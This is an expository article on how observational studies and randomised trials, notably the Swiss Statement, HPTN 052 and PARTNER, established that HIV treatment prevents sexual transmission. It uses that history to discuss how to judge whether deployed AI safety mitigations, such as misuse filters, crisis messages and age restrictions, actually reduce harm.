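# Observational evidence and randomised trials in showing that a safety measure works: HIV treatment, HPTN 052 and deployed AI mitigations

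## Background: the HIV case, the AI question and the terms of evidence

Many safety measures come into use before anyone has shown that they prevent harm. Showing this afterwards is hard because the people who get the measure usually differ from those who do not. They may be sicker, richer, more careful or more closely supervised, and any of these differences, rather than the measure itself, could explain why they suffer more or less harm. Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for a long time, and HIV treatment is one of their best-documented cases.

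In January 2008 the Swiss National AIDS Commission told the country's doctors that people whose treatment fully suppresses HIV do not pass the virus on through sex. The advice soon became known as the Swiss Statement. Its English version, *HIV-positive individuals not suffering from any other STD* (Vernazza, Hirschel and colleagues, 2014), limits the claim to patients who take their drugs as prescribed, have had no detectable virus for six months and have no other sexually transmitted disease. No randomised trial of the question had reported when the advice appeared. In 2011, *Prevention of HIV-1 Infection with Early Antiretroviral Therapy* (Cohen, Chen and colleagues) described HPTN 052, a randomised trial in nine countries in which early treatment cut transmission within couples by 96%.

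AI developers now make similar safety claims. They add a filter or a crisis message to a product that people already use, and say that it reduces harm. Whether the steps that settled the HIV question could also settle these claims depends on what each step contributed. The usual account of the HIV case misstates two of those contributions.

### HIV, its treatment and the couples in the studies

HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus, infects cells of the immune system. Without treatment, it eventually leads to AIDS, the advanced stage in which opportunistic infections and certain cancers develop. Antiretroviral therapy (ART) is a combination of drugs, usually three or more, that stops the virus from multiplying. Older papers often call it HAART, for "highly active" antiretroviral therapy. According to *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026) from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS,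 41.0 million people were living with HIV in 2025 and 32.1 million were on ART.

Doctors track the treatment's progress by measuring the viral load, the number of copies of HIV in a millilitre of blood. A typical infected participant had about 25,000 copies on entering HPTN 052. Three months later, 89% of those who had started treatment immediately were below 400. "Undetectable" means too low for the laboratory's test to pick up, but the cut-off used in practice varies. The Swiss commission used 40 copies, while PARTNER, a later European study, used 200.

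Viral load matters for transmission as well as for the patient's health. In *The evidence for U=U (Undetectable = Untransmittable)*, Collins describes a study published in 2000 that followed 415 couples in Rakai, Uganda, before ART was available there. The risk to the uninfected partner rose with the infected partner's viral load. Nobody caught the virus in the 51 couples where the infected partner's load was under 1,500 copies.

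Couples in which one partner has HIV and the other does not are called serodiscordant (newer papers prefer "serodifferent"). These couples suit research on transmission because investigators know who is exposed to whom, and for how long. The uninfected partner could still catch HIV from someone else, so when that partner becomes infected, investigators compare the genes of the two partners' viruses. If the comparison traces the infection to the study partner, it is called a linked transmission. In HPTN 052, 39 partners acquired HIV, and 28 of the infections were linked.

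### Comparing people who differ

In an observational study, researchers compare people or periods by recording who gets a measure and what happens to them, without assigning the measure themselves. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the measure, so that is the only systematic difference between the groups. Some questions cannot be studied in a trial. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* gives the example of nursing homes, whose ownership researchers could not ethically or practically assign at random. Trials can also be flawed, for instance by enrolling too few people to detect an effect.

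The main weakness of observational studies is confounding, which occurs when something besides the measure differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Suppose a pill that does nothing to prevent HIV goes on sale to serodiscordant couples. With or without the pill, careful couples, who nearly always use condoms, see 1 infection per 100 couples in a year, and less careful couples see 10. But careful couples are more likely to buy the pill, so they make up 800 of every 1,000 couples who buy it and only 200 of every 1,000 who don't.

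| Group | Careful couples | Less careful couples | Infections in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 couples with the pill | 800, with 8 infections | 200, with 20 infections | 28 |
| 1,000 couples without it | 200, with 2 infections | 800, with 80 infections | 82 |

The buyers have 66% fewer infections even though the pill does nothing. An analyst could discover this by comparing careful couples only with other careful couples, whose infection rate is 1 in 100 with or without the pill, but only if condom use had been recorded. Tossing a coin to decide which couples get the pill solves the problem even if nobody has thought of condoms, because each group of 1,000 would contain about 500 careful couples and see about 55 infections.

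Real data are messier, and their biases can act in opposite directions. *Effectiveness of HAART in Reducing Heterosexual Transmission of HIV* (Castilla, 2005) covers 393 couples in which one partner had diagnosed HIV and the other took a first HIV test at a Madrid clinic between 1991 and 2003. None of the tested partners of people on combination therapy had HIV, compared with 8.6% of the partners of people who had never had treatment. The share of tested partners with HIV also fell over time, from 10.3% before combination therapy was introduced to 1.9% from 1999 onwards.

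Over the same period, though, the proportion of couples having sex without condoms fell from 57% to 46%, and sexually transmitted infections among the patients fell from 9.8% to 0.9%. Either change could have reduced transmission without the drugs. On the other hand, doctors tended to treat the sickest patients, who are also the most infectious, which would make the drugs look less effective than they are. Castilla adjusted for these differences statistically and still found a decline over time. But adjustment can only account for measured differences, and Castilla acknowledged that other causes remained possible.

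### Rates, ratios and margins of error

People stay in a study for different lengths of time, so epidemiologists measure follow-up in person-years. One person-year is one person followed for one year, so a hundred people followed for one year and fifty followed for two both make 100 person-years. When the unit is the couple, the measure is called couple-years. In HPTN 052, Cohen and colleagues recorded 1 linked transmission in 1,585 person-years among couples assigned to early treatment, and 27 in 1,567 among couples assigned to delayed treatment. The rates were about 0.06 and 1.7 linked transmissions per 100 person-years.

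The hazard ratio is the event rate in one group divided by the rate in the other over the follow-up, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Here it was 0.04, so the rate was 96% lower with early treatment.

Chance affects any such estimate, and the confidence interval, conventionally set at 95%, gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For HPTN 052 it ran from 0.01 to 0.27, which corresponds to reductions of 99% to 73%. The interval is wide because few infections occurred in the early-treatment group. Two more would have raised the ratio from 0.04 to about 0.11. Every value in the interval represents a large reduction, but the size of the remaining risk is uncertain.

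A count of zero also has a margin of error, which matters a great deal for HIV. If the true rate would produce *m* infections on average over a study, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−*m*</sup>. That chance falls to 2.5%, the cut-off for the upper end of a 95% interval, when *m* is about 3.7. When a study records no infections, the upper end of the interval for the rate is therefore about 3.7 divided by the years of follow-up.

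The PARTNER study illustrates the rule. It followed couples who had sex without condoms while the infected partner's viral load was suppressed. *Sexual Activity Without Condoms and Risk of HIV Transmission in Serodifferent Couples* (Rodger, Cambiano and colleagues, 2016) reported no linked transmission in 1,238 couple-years, giving an upper limit of 0.30 per 100 couple-years. *Risk of HIV transmission through condomless sex in serodifferent gay couples* (Rodger, Cambiano and colleagues, 2019) covered only gay couples and again reported none, in 1,593 couple-years, giving a limit of 0.23. As long as the count stays at zero, only more follow-up can lower the limit further.

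### The order of events, and two corrections

In 1965 the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, including its strength, its consistency across studies and whether the outcome changes with the dose. Nosyk, Audoin and colleagues (2013) applied them to HIV treatment in *Examining the evidence on the causal effect of HAART on transmission*.

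| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | Studies of couples in Uganda and Spain find no infected partners where viral load is low or the patient is on combination therapy | Observational |
| January 2008 | Swiss Statement | Expert judgement on observational and biological evidence |
| 2011 | HPTN 052 reports 96% fewer linked transmissions with early treatment | Randomised trial |
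| 2013 | Nosyk and colleagues apply Bradford Hill's criteria | Review, with the trial included |
| 2016 | Full results of PARTNER's first phase, heterosexual and gay couples, after interim results in 2014 | Observational |
| 2019 | Final PARTNER results, gay couples | Observational |

HPTN 052 opened its main enrolment in June 2007, seven months before the Swiss statement came out, so the trial did not begin as a response. Vernazza, the commission's former chair, and Bernard recall in *HIV is not transmitted under fully suppressive therapy* (2016) that the commission's members knew about the trial and expected no results until 2016.

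The Swiss Statement of 2008 does not mention Bradford Hill. In it, Vernazza and colleagues cite studies of couples and measurements of virus in genital fluids, and judge this evidence sufficient while conceding that it falls short of strict scientific proof. A common account nevertheless says that experts accepted the Swiss position because the observational evidence met Bradford Hill's criteria, and that HPTN 052 then proved them right. The formal review by Nosyk and colleagues came two years after the trial and relies on HPTN 052 itself as its experimental evidence. It therefore cannot show that the criteria gave the right answer before a trial did.

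The other correction is that HPTN 052 established a large reduction in transmission relative to couples who waited for treatment, but could not establish that the risk without condoms is close to zero. About 95% of the infected participants in both groups said they always used condoms, and Rodger and colleagues noted in 2019 that participants had reported only 63.4 couple-years without them. Even if no infections occurred in that time, the rule for zero counts gives an upper limit of about 5.8 per 100 couple-years, more than three times the rate that Cohen and colleagues saw in the couples assigned to wait. The phrase "effectively zero" comes from the PARTNER papers, which are observational. Official wording followed in 2023, when, according to the International AIDS Society's *What you need to know*, a World Health Organization policy brief used "zero risk" for people with an undetectable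 viral load and "almost zero or negligible risk" for those whose virus is suppressed but still detectable.

### AI mitigations, and three claims about them

A mitigation is a change that developers make to an AI system, or to the rules for its use, to reduce harm. It is deployed once the public is using the system with the change in place.

- A misuse filter is often a second model that reads requests and draft answers, and blocks those that would help someone build a weapon, say, or break into a computer network.
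- A changed response to users in distress alters what a chatbot does when somebody writes about suicide. It might break off a role-play, give the number of a crisis line and encourage the person to call.
- An age restriction closes a service, or some of its features, to users under 18. The company may rely on a stated date of birth, an identity check or an estimate from the way a person writes.

All of them are prone to confounding. Teenagers who give their true age probably differ from those who lie about it. Users who receive a crisis message are more distressed than users who don't, because distress triggers the message, so a naive comparison could make it look dangerous. Giving priority to the sickest patients had the same effect in Madrid, in a milder form. A company may also tighten its filter in the month it releases a new model, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects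 of the two changes.

A developer who says that a mitigation works may mean only that it has changed the system's outputs. For example, a filter may block more of the dangerous requests in a test set, or a chatbot may give the crisis number more often. Engineers can show this comparatively easily by running the old and new versions on the same prompts. The equivalent in HIV treatment is a fall in viral load. Both are surrogate outcomes, which are easier to measure than the harm itself and are used in its place.

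A stronger claim is that the mitigation reduces harm to the people who use the system, or harm that they do with it. Evidence for this has to come from counts of injuries, deaths, frauds or attacks, rather than refusals. HPTN 052 provided such evidence for HIV by counting new infections in the partners of people who took the treatment. The treatment protected partners who did not take it themselves, and the people a misuse filter protects may likewise never have used the product.

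A safeguard can reduce the harm connected with one product without reducing total harm in society. A 15-year-old shut out of one companion chatbot may sign up to another with weaker safeguards, and a would-be attacker may switch from a filtered model to an unfiltered one.

HIV researchers faced the same gap. *HIV Treatment as Prevention*, a 2012 review of population-level studies, found that nearly all of them linked wider treatment to lower transmission. But the studies compared rates before and after treatment arrived, or followed trends over time, which left them open to the same kind of confounding as the Madrid data. McCormack, Gafos and colleagues, who included the lead investigator of HPTN 052, wrote in *Biomedical Prevention* (2014) that after the trial the message for individual couples was clear but the public health benefit was "not so clear". New infections among gay men were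 rising in several countries with strong treatment programmes. By then, four randomised trials in sub-Saharan Africa were testing whether treatment lowers infections across whole populations.

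## What the Swiss Statement claimed in 2008 and how it argued

The Swiss Statement was a five-page article in *Schweizerische Ärztezeitung*, a journal for the country's doctors. Vernazza, Hirschel and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title, *HIV-infizierte Menschen ohne andere STD sind unter wirksamer antiretroviraler Therapie sexuell nicht infektiös*, which means that people with HIV who are on effective treatment and have no other sexually transmitted disease are not sexually infectious. Each of the statement's three conditions rules out a situation where virus may be present.

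- The patient takes the drugs consistently, and a doctor checks that they work. The viral load climbs again within days or weeks of stopping, and doctors had documented at least one transmission in that interval.
- The viral load has stayed below the limit of detection for at least six months. This excludes people who have only just started treatment.
- The patient has no other sexually transmitted infection. Urethritis, for example, raises the amount of HIV in semen, though only slightly in people on effective treatment. The Swiss AIDS Federation has since dropped this condition. Its advice page, aids.ch's *HIV-positive and no longer infectious?*, cites newer studies in which other infections made no difference.

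The title implies that there is no risk, but the text allows for a small one. Vernazza and colleagues put the risk of sex without a condom at clearly below 1 in 100,000, conceded that they could not exclude a remaining risk, and judged it negligible. They gave no unit for the figure, but Vernazza and Bernard treated it as a risk per sex act when they defended it in 2016. For a couple who have sex 100 times a year, that would be up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

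The Statement's practical advice was more cautious than its headline claim. In a steady couple, it left the decision about condoms to the HIV-negative partner, who would bear the consequences of a mistake. It advised everyone else to keep using protection, because nobody can check a casual partner's claim to be on effective treatment. The Commission also advised against starting treatment early just to prevent transmission, except in highly motivated patients. It doubted that people with no medical need for the drugs would keep taking them, and irregular use leads to drug-resistant virus. HPTN 052 would test early treatment, so it addressed a different question from the Statement.

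### The couples behind the claim

The evidence linking viral load to transmission came from the Rakai study in Uganda. In *Viral Load and Heterosexual Transmission of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1*, Quinn, Wawer and colleagues recorded 90 infections among 415 initially uninfected partners, a rate of 11.8 per 100 person-years. Each tenfold rise in viral load multiplied the rate by 2.45, with a confidence interval of 1.85 to 3.26. Confounding is less likely to explain an effect that grows steadily with the dose, which is why Bradford Hill included such a gradient among his considerations for judging causation. Condoms cannot explain the absence of infections at low viral loads, because 89% of the uninfected partners never used them.

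But nobody in rural Uganda was taking ART. The 51 people with under 1,500 copies had naturally low viral loads, and the Commission had to assume that lowering the load with drugs would have the same effect. The Rakai data also showed no infections among the 50 circumcised men with infected wives over 106 person-years, while uncircumcised men caught HIV at a rate of 16.7 per 100 person-years. A later randomised trial in Kisumu, Kenya, found that circumcision gave 65% protection (Mascolini, Kort and Gilden, 2009, *XVII International AIDS Conference*). The comparison is loose because the men in Kisumu were not all married to women with HIV, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the Rakai figure that circumcision gave complete protection.

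The Commission misdescribed the Madrid study as a longitudinal one in which no partner of a treated person became infected over 14 years, against a "transmission rate" of 8.6% without treatment. Each partner took only one test, so the 8.6% is the share of untreated people's partners who already had HIV at the first visit, not a transmission rate. The study therefore adds no person-years to the total.

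Much of the contrast also comes from comparing different periods. Castilla and colleagues found that between 1999 and 2003, when combination therapy was fully available, 3.7% of the partners of untreated people had HIV and none of the partners of treated people did. That is about 2 in 54 compared with 0 in 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two years after the Statement, the same clinic published *Combined antiretroviral treatment and heterosexual transmission of HIV-1*, in which Del Romero, Castilla and colleagues followed couples over time. They observed no transmission from treated partners in 417 couple-years and about 7,400 risky exposures, which puts the upper limit of the risk at 1 in 2,000 exposures. Untreated partners transmitted HIV five times in about 11,000 exposures. The difference in risk per exposure could still have been due to chance (P = 0.16). In the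 clinic's enlarged series of first visits, 69% of the treated couples had got together after the HIV diagnosis, compared with 34% of the untreated ones. Couples who know about the virus from the start may well behave differently, although the difference in transmission between treated and untreated partners persisted when the researchers analysed those couples separately.

The Brazilian evidence was a conference abstract on 93 couples in Porto Alegre. The infected partner began treatment in 41 of them. Six partners caught HIV, all from untreated people with viral loads of at least 1,000 copies. If treatment had no effect and all couples faced equal risk, all six infections would fall among the other 52 couples only about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the couples were not randomised, and Vernazza and colleagues give no follow-up times.

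The Commission's most direct evidence on sex without condoms came from 62 Spanish couples who had conceived naturally. Barreiro, del Romero and colleagues (2006), in *Natural Pregnancies in HIV-Serodiscordant Couples Receiving Successful Antiretroviral Therapy*, counted 76 pregnancies and no infections of the HIV-negative partner. The Commission described all the partners with HIV as men, but in 22 couples it was the woman who had HIV. The study used past records from three clinics and included only couples who had conceived, so it would have missed a couple who gave up trying because the second partner became infected. No one knew how often the couples had had sex without a condom.

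For gay men, the Commission had only a trend over time. In a San Francisco cohort, new infections per partnership fell by 60%, from 0.12 in 1994–1996 to 0.048 in 1996–1999, as combination therapy arrived. This evidence has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison. *Full 5-Page Swiss HIV Report Now in English* (Petrelis, 2008), which contains an amateur translation, misprints the second figure as 0.0048, making the fall look like 96%.

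### Babies and genital fluids

Transmission from mother to child offered a useful parallel, because there too the risk depends on the viral load. Treatment reduces that risk, but not to zero. Barreiro and colleagues cite a rate of 1% to 2% in rich countries, and one baby in their own series acquired HIV although the mother's virus had been undetectable at all five visits before the birth. The case weakens the parallel as support for a risk near zero, but it doesn't refute the Swiss claim, because birth exposes a child in ways that sex does not expose a partner.

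The biological argument was that treatment clears the virus from the fluids that carry it. Studies had shown that HIV's genetic material, RNA, fell to undetectable levels in semen and vaginal fluid during treatment. Some cells in these fluids still contained viral genes, but the Commission replied that these were not complete, infectious viruses, and that infected cells in semen lacked a form of viral DNA that marks active multiplication.

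Critics pointed to patients who had virus in their semen but none detectable in their blood. Barreiro and co-authors acknowledged in 2007 that some studies had found this in 2% to 8% of treated patients. They attributed it to weaker drug combinations, poor immune status or genital infections. The Swiss conditions exclude genital infections.

In 2008, neither side could say how much virus in semen mattered, because it was a surrogate outcome whose relation to infection nobody had measured directly. The Commission's evidence that the risk approaches zero as virus disappears from semen was a probabilistic model. *Genital HIV-1 RNA predicts risk of heterosexual HIV-1 transmission* (2011) describes the first study to compare genital virus with heterosexual transmission itself, in 2,521 African couples.

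### What a count of zero can show

For a study with no infections, the upper limit of 3.7 divided by the years of follow-up comes from a 95% interval that allows 2.5% error at each end. Since a rate cannot be below zero, statisticians often put the whole 5% at the upper end, which lowers 3.7 to almost exactly 3. The resulting rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at about 3/*n* when *n* observations produce no event.

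Vernazza and Bernard put the follow-up of treated couples available in 2008 at less than 200 years. With no infections observed, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5 infections per 100 person-years, and a higher one if the true total was well under 200. They wrote "in the range of" 1 per 100. How strongly this supports treatment depends on how many infections would have occurred without it. At the Rakai rate, 200 years would have produced about 24 infections, so observing none is strong evidence of a large reduction. At the rate Del Romero and colleagues later saw in untreated Madrid couples, 0.6 per 100 couple-years, the expected number would have been 1.2, and there would have been a 30% chance of observing none even if treatment had no effect.

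Either way, the cohorts were too small to support a risk of 1 in 100,000 per act. At three acts a month, the frequency Vernazza and Bernard assumed, their 200 couple-years contain 7,200 acts. Even if no couple had ever used a condom, the upper limit on the risk would be 1 in 2,400 per act. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 acts without an infection, or about 8,300 couple-years without condoms, roughly 40 times what the cohorts had.

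Doctors had already argued over this problem. dos Santos, Jimenez and colleagues (2007), in *How Safe Is Unprotected Sex Between Discordant Couples to Conceive*, objected that 62 couples were too few to call the risk negligible. Barreiro and two co-authors agreed that larger numbers were needed. They replied that, at an average heterosexual risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per act, establishing safety would take 3,000 to 30,000 pregnancies. Those figures follow from the rule of three if each pregnancy takes one act. If each of the 76 conceptions instead took ten acts, at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per act, the average number of infections would be 0.76 even without treatment, and the chance of seeing none would be 47%.

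The Commission admitted that nobody can prove that an unlikely event never happens. Its example, quoted in aidsmap's *Swiss experts say individuals with undetectable viral load and no STI cannot transmit HIV*, was that finding no transmission among 100 couples in two years would not rule out some among 10,000 couples in ten years. It compared its position with that of health authorities in 1986, who announced that kissing does not transmit HIV. Vernazza and Bernard know of only one study that properly examined household contact, which found no infections among 100 contacts. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 3% (they print 30%, apparently a slip). People believe that kissing is safe because no case has been found among the millions who kiss.

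### The argument from missing cases

Vernazza and Bernard considered the same reasoning their strongest argument about treatment. By 2008, hundreds of thousands of people had been on ART for years, many of them had sex without condoms, and nobody had published a case of transmission from someone with suppressed virus. They wrote that if the risk were above 1 in 100,000 acts, at least one report should have appeared. They listed the inputs but not the calculation, which appears to be as follows.

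| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People on treatment in Europe and the US | 400,000 for five years | 2,000,000 person-years |
| Those with a steady partner | 30% | 600,000 person-years |
| Those not using condoms | 25% | 150,000 person-years |
| Sex acts | 3 a month | 5,400,000 acts |
| Infections | 1 in 100,000 acts | 54 |
| Published cases | 1% of infections | 0.54 |

The expected number of published cases is about 0.5, which gives a 58% chance of seeing none. The absence of published cases is therefore little evidence of whether the risk is above or below 1 in 100,000. The Swiss Statement may have combined the inputs differently. For instance, leaving out the 30% for steady partners raises the expected number to 1.8, but the chance of seeing none is still 17%.

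The 95% limit is the risk at which 3 published cases would be expected. If only 1% of cases were reported, the 5.4 million acts would be equivalent to 54,000 fully observed ones, giving a limit of 3/54,000, or 1 in 18,000 per act. This is five to six times weaker than the Commission's figure, but it equals 0.2 infections per 100 couple-years, much lower than the 1.5 that the cohorts could establish.

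The argument then depends entirely on the 1%, which is a guess. A case reaches a journal only if the partner takes a test, someone establishes that the virus was suppressed at the time and that no third person was the source, and a doctor writes it up.

| Share of cases published | Upper limit per act | Upper limit per 100 couple-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 180,000 | 0.02 |
| 5.6% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 |
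| 1% | 1 in 18,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,800 | 2 |

The Commission's figure was comfortably right if doctors published one case in ten, but if they published one in a thousand, the worldwide absence of published cases was weaker evidence than 200 years of cohort data. An AI developer who cites an absence of reported incidents faces the same uncertainty. The calculation also makes other generous assumptions. It treats everyone on ART as fully suppressed, although 21% of the treated patients with a viral load result in Del Romero and colleagues' series still had detectable virus at the first visit, and it counts every steady partner as HIV-negative.

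A better version of the argument relies on settings where a case would be hard to miss. In infekt.ch's *HIV-Transmission under HAART* (2008), Vernazza pointed out that almost 20% of patients in the Swiss HIV Cohort Study did not consistently use condoms with a steady HIV-negative partner. Doctors saw these patients regularly, so the reporting rate should have been far above 1%. However, he did not give the number of couple-years, which is needed to calculate a limit.

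One possible case was reported from Frankfurt in 2008. The transmission was documented, but it could have happened before treatment or shortly after it began, when the Swiss conditions would not yet have applied, so Vernazza and Bernard did not count it. Counting it would move the 95% limit from 1 in 18,000 to about 1 in 11,000, but the reporting rate matters more. They also argued in 2016 that the continuing absence of cases had at least doubled the evidence, and that the controversy had given doctors a reason to look for cases. Greater scrutiny does make the absence of reported cases more informative, though by an unknown amount.

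### Small risks that add up

The most detailed objection appeared in *The Lancet* in July 2008. Wilson, Law and colleagues (2008), in *Relation between HIV viral load and infectiousness*, accepted that the risk of a single act was small and calculated what it would come to over years. They took the Rakai finding, a factor of 2.45 for every tenfold change in viral load, and extended it downwards:

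β₁ = β₀ × 2.45<sup>log₁₀(V₁/V₀)</sup>

Here β₀ is the risk per act at the usual untreated load V₀, about 32,000 copies, and β₁ is the risk per act at the treated load V₁, which Wilson and colleagues set at 10 copies. The load falls by 3.5 tenfold steps, and 2.45<sup>−3.5</sup> is about 0.043, so treatment removes roughly 96% of the risk per act. The cumulative risk over *n* acts is 1 − (1 − β₁)<sup>*n*</sup>. They applied this to 10,000 couples having sex 100 times a year for ten years.

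| Direction of transmission | Risk per act | Infections without condoms | Infections with condoms in 80% of acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | 2.2 in 100,000 | 215 | 52 |
| Man to woman | 4.3 in 100,000 | 425 | 104 |
| Man to man | 43 in 100,000 | 3,524 | 990 |

The model predicted that infections would roughly quadruple if couples accepted the Commission's claim and stopped using condoms. It also explained why no infections had been observed in the cohorts. Among 100 couples followed for a year, it predicted 0.43 infections from men to women, so zero was the most likely result.

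Vernazza's main reply was that the formula never gives a risk of zero, however little virus remains. If there is a threshold below which HIV does not spread, the model overstates the risk, and Rakai had no infections below 1,500 copies from which to estimate a threshold. Wilson and colleagues conceded the point, calling the assumption "key, but ultimately unverifiable". The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of curve. Williams (2011) fitted two curves to data on viral load and transmission in *Determinants of sexual transmission of HV*. One implied that treatment cuts transmission by 91.6%, the other by 99.5%, so the remaining risk differs by a factor of about 17.

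Vernazza also objected that the Rakai couples had other sexually transmitted infections, which the Swiss conditions exclude. He noted that, by the model's figures, treatment without condoms was about as safe as condoms without treatment, which health authorities already called safer sex. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the Commission reckless, but not to Wilson and colleagues' point that a couple using both would be safer than one using either alone.

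For heterosexual couples, the two sides were closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. The model's estimates are only two to four times the Commission's ceiling of 1 in 100,000. The lack of published cases cannot show which side was right, because even at 4.3 in 100,000, the 5.4 million acts would have led on average to about 230 infections and 2.3 published reports, with a 10% chance of no reports.

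### Anal sex and condoms

The Commission's cohorts included only heterosexual couples, so the main gap in the evidence concerned gay men. At the international AIDS conference in August 2008, Suzanna Attia of the University of Bern presented a review that, according to Mascolini and colleagues, included no studies of men who have sex with men and none of patients on successful treatment. The closest evidence came from heterosexual couples in which the infected partner was untreated and had a viral load below 400 copies. Among these couples, there was one transmission in about 900 patient-years.

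Wilson and colleagues had no data on anal sex at low viral loads either. They assumed that the Rakai gradient applied and started from a higher untreated risk of 1 in 100 acts. Vernazza found the result implausible, and here the lack of reported cases gives his objection some support. If a third of the 5.4 million acts had been anal sex between men, the model would predict about 780 infections and eight published reports. Vernazza and Bernard later added that the absence of cases should be most informative among gay men, because they are the group most affected by HIV. But an infection is harder to trace to one source when a man has several partners, which would lower the reporting rate. The question remained unresolved until PARTNER followed gay couples.

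Many critics worried less about the claim than about how people would respond to it. Some accepted it but thought the Commission should have kept quiet, fearing that patients would stop using condoms and spread HIV and other infections. The Commission had looked for signs of this beforehand. Condom use was already falling and syphilis rising among gay men, but in San Francisco, which had good records, HIV had not risen with syphilis.

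Vernazza and Bernard report that after 2008, sex without condoms became much more common among patients in the Swiss cohort, but new HIV infections in the country fell steadily and the feared epidemic did not occur. This is a before-and-after comparison in one country, and treatment was spreading over the same period. By 2012 treatment had suppressed the virus in 85% of people with diagnosed HIV, so nobody can tell from these figures what effect the announcement itself had.

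### Why the Commission did not wait

Results from HPTN 052 were not expected until 2016, and the Commission expected them to be less precise than its own estimate. It calculated from the trial's protocol that even if no suppressed partner transmitted HIV, the upper limit would be about 0.3 transmissions per 100 partner-years. At three acts a month, that is 1 in 12,000 acts, compared with the Commission's 1 in 18,000. But the Commission inferred its figure from the absence of reported cases, so it was right only if the guess about reporting was right, whereas the trial would count infections directly.

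At the time, Swiss courts were convicting people with suppressed virus for having sex without a condom, sometimes even when the partner knew about the HIV and had agreed. Sentences ran from 18 months to four years, with fines of up to 80,000 francs. The Commission's legal experts wanted a clear statement to stop these convictions, and the Swiss Statement says explicitly that such sex does not meet the definition of attempted spreading of a dangerous disease or attempted bodily harm. After reading the statement, a deputy prosecutor in Geneva asked for a conviction to be reconsidered, and the court quashed it.

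The uncertainty also affected couples who wanted children. Since 1996 the hospital in St. Gallen had helped provide insemination with processed semen, which cost more than natural conception and succeeded less often. By the early 2000s all the men in these couples had suppressed virus, but their partners thought the risk of infection was far higher than the doctors did. In 2003 the doctors began telling couples that the risk was 1 in 100 partner-years or lower. All but one couple then chose to conceive naturally, timing sex to fertile days, with the woman taking preventive drugs.

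The Commission's third concern was honest counselling. Some Swiss doctors were already reassuring patients in private, while others warned that sex without condoms was risky even if both partners had HIV. Vernazza and Bernard also saw a double standard. US health authorities told people with hepatitis C that they need not change their sex lives with a steady partner, although doctors had documented heterosexual transmission of that virus.

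These were good reasons to publish in 2008, but they did not require so strong a claim. The couples in St. Gallen had based their choice on a risk of 1 in 100 a year, which the cohorts could roughly support. "Not sexually infectious" went well beyond that, and to go that far the Commission relied on the absence of reported cases.

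## Bradford Hill's viewpoints and the later case for HIV treatment as prevention

The Swiss Commission could have weighed its evidence using advice that Bradford Hill gave in January 1965, in his presidential address to the Section of Occupational Medicine of the Royal Society of Medicine. His lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, dealt with hazards at work. A doctor may notice that workers exposed to a certain dust often get a respiratory illness, and usually has only such observations as evidence. Hill proposed nine "viewpoints" for the doctor to consider before concluding that the dust causes the illness. The table lists them alongside the evidence that Nosyk and colleagues offered for HIV treatment in 2013.

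| Viewpoint | Hill's question | Answer for HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the difference in rates? | Over 90% less transmission |
| Consistency | Have different people found it, in different places and by different methods? | Yes, in couples, drug users and whole populations, with some exceptions |
| Specificity | Is the association confined to one exposure and one outcome? | HIV diagnoses fell in British Columbia and Taiwan while syphilis did not |
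| Temporality | Did the supposed cause come first? | Treatment began before transmission fell |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Transmission rises with viral load and falls with better drugs and wider treatment |
| Plausibility | Does a known mechanism explain it? | Treatment suppresses the virus in blood and sexual fluids |
| Coherence | Does it fit what doctors know about the disease? | Yes |
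| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes, in HPTN 052 and in trials with pregnant women |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Treating tuberculosis or genital herpes makes patients less infectious |

Hill intended his nine viewpoints to help answer a single question, whether any other explanation of the facts is as likely as cause and effect. He did not intend them as a checklist. He rejected hard-and-fast rules for accepting cause and effect, and said that none of the nine could settle the matter or "be required as a *sine qua non*". He made no exception for temporality, though many epidemiologists now do. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) incorrectly states that he exempted it.

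Experiment is one of Hill's nine viewpoints, and he thought it might give the strongest support of all. He used the term broadly, to include cases where a factory reduces dust or people stop smoking and the investigator checks whether disease falls. A randomised trial is the most rigorous version of this, so it makes little sense to treat Hill's viewpoints as an alternative to trials. In 2008, the relevant trials had tested HIV drugs in pregnant women, and the Commission had no trial of sexual transmission.

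### Extending the trial's result

By 2013, HPTN 052 had already shown that early treatment reduces transmission in heterosexual couples. Nosyk and colleagues were concerned that guidelines still recommended treatment as prevention mainly for stable heterosexual couples, although a substantial share of infections occur outside such couples. They used the viewpoints to argue that the effect also holds in other groups, and concluded that the evidence "meets each of the Bradford Hill criteria".

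For people who inject drugs, the review cited Wood and colleagues, who found that each tenfold fall in a community's median viral load was associated with a 3.3-fold fall in new infections, after adjustment for syringe sharing and unsafe sex. For whole populations, it cited an analysis of British Columbia led by Julio Montaner, the review's corresponding author. The number of people on treatment there rose from 837 in 1996 to 5,413 in 2009, while annual new diagnoses fell from 702 to 338.

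Nosyk and colleagues offered explanations for three studies that did not support HIV treatment as prevention. New infections among gay men in San Francisco had not fallen when treatment first spread, but unprotected sex had increased there. Castel and colleagues found no link between a community's viral load and new cases, but they had viral loads for only 4.8% to 33.4% of diagnosed cases. A study of couples in Henan, China, found no protection from treatment, but the researchers had no data on viral load or on whether patients took their drugs. A later national study in China did find protection.

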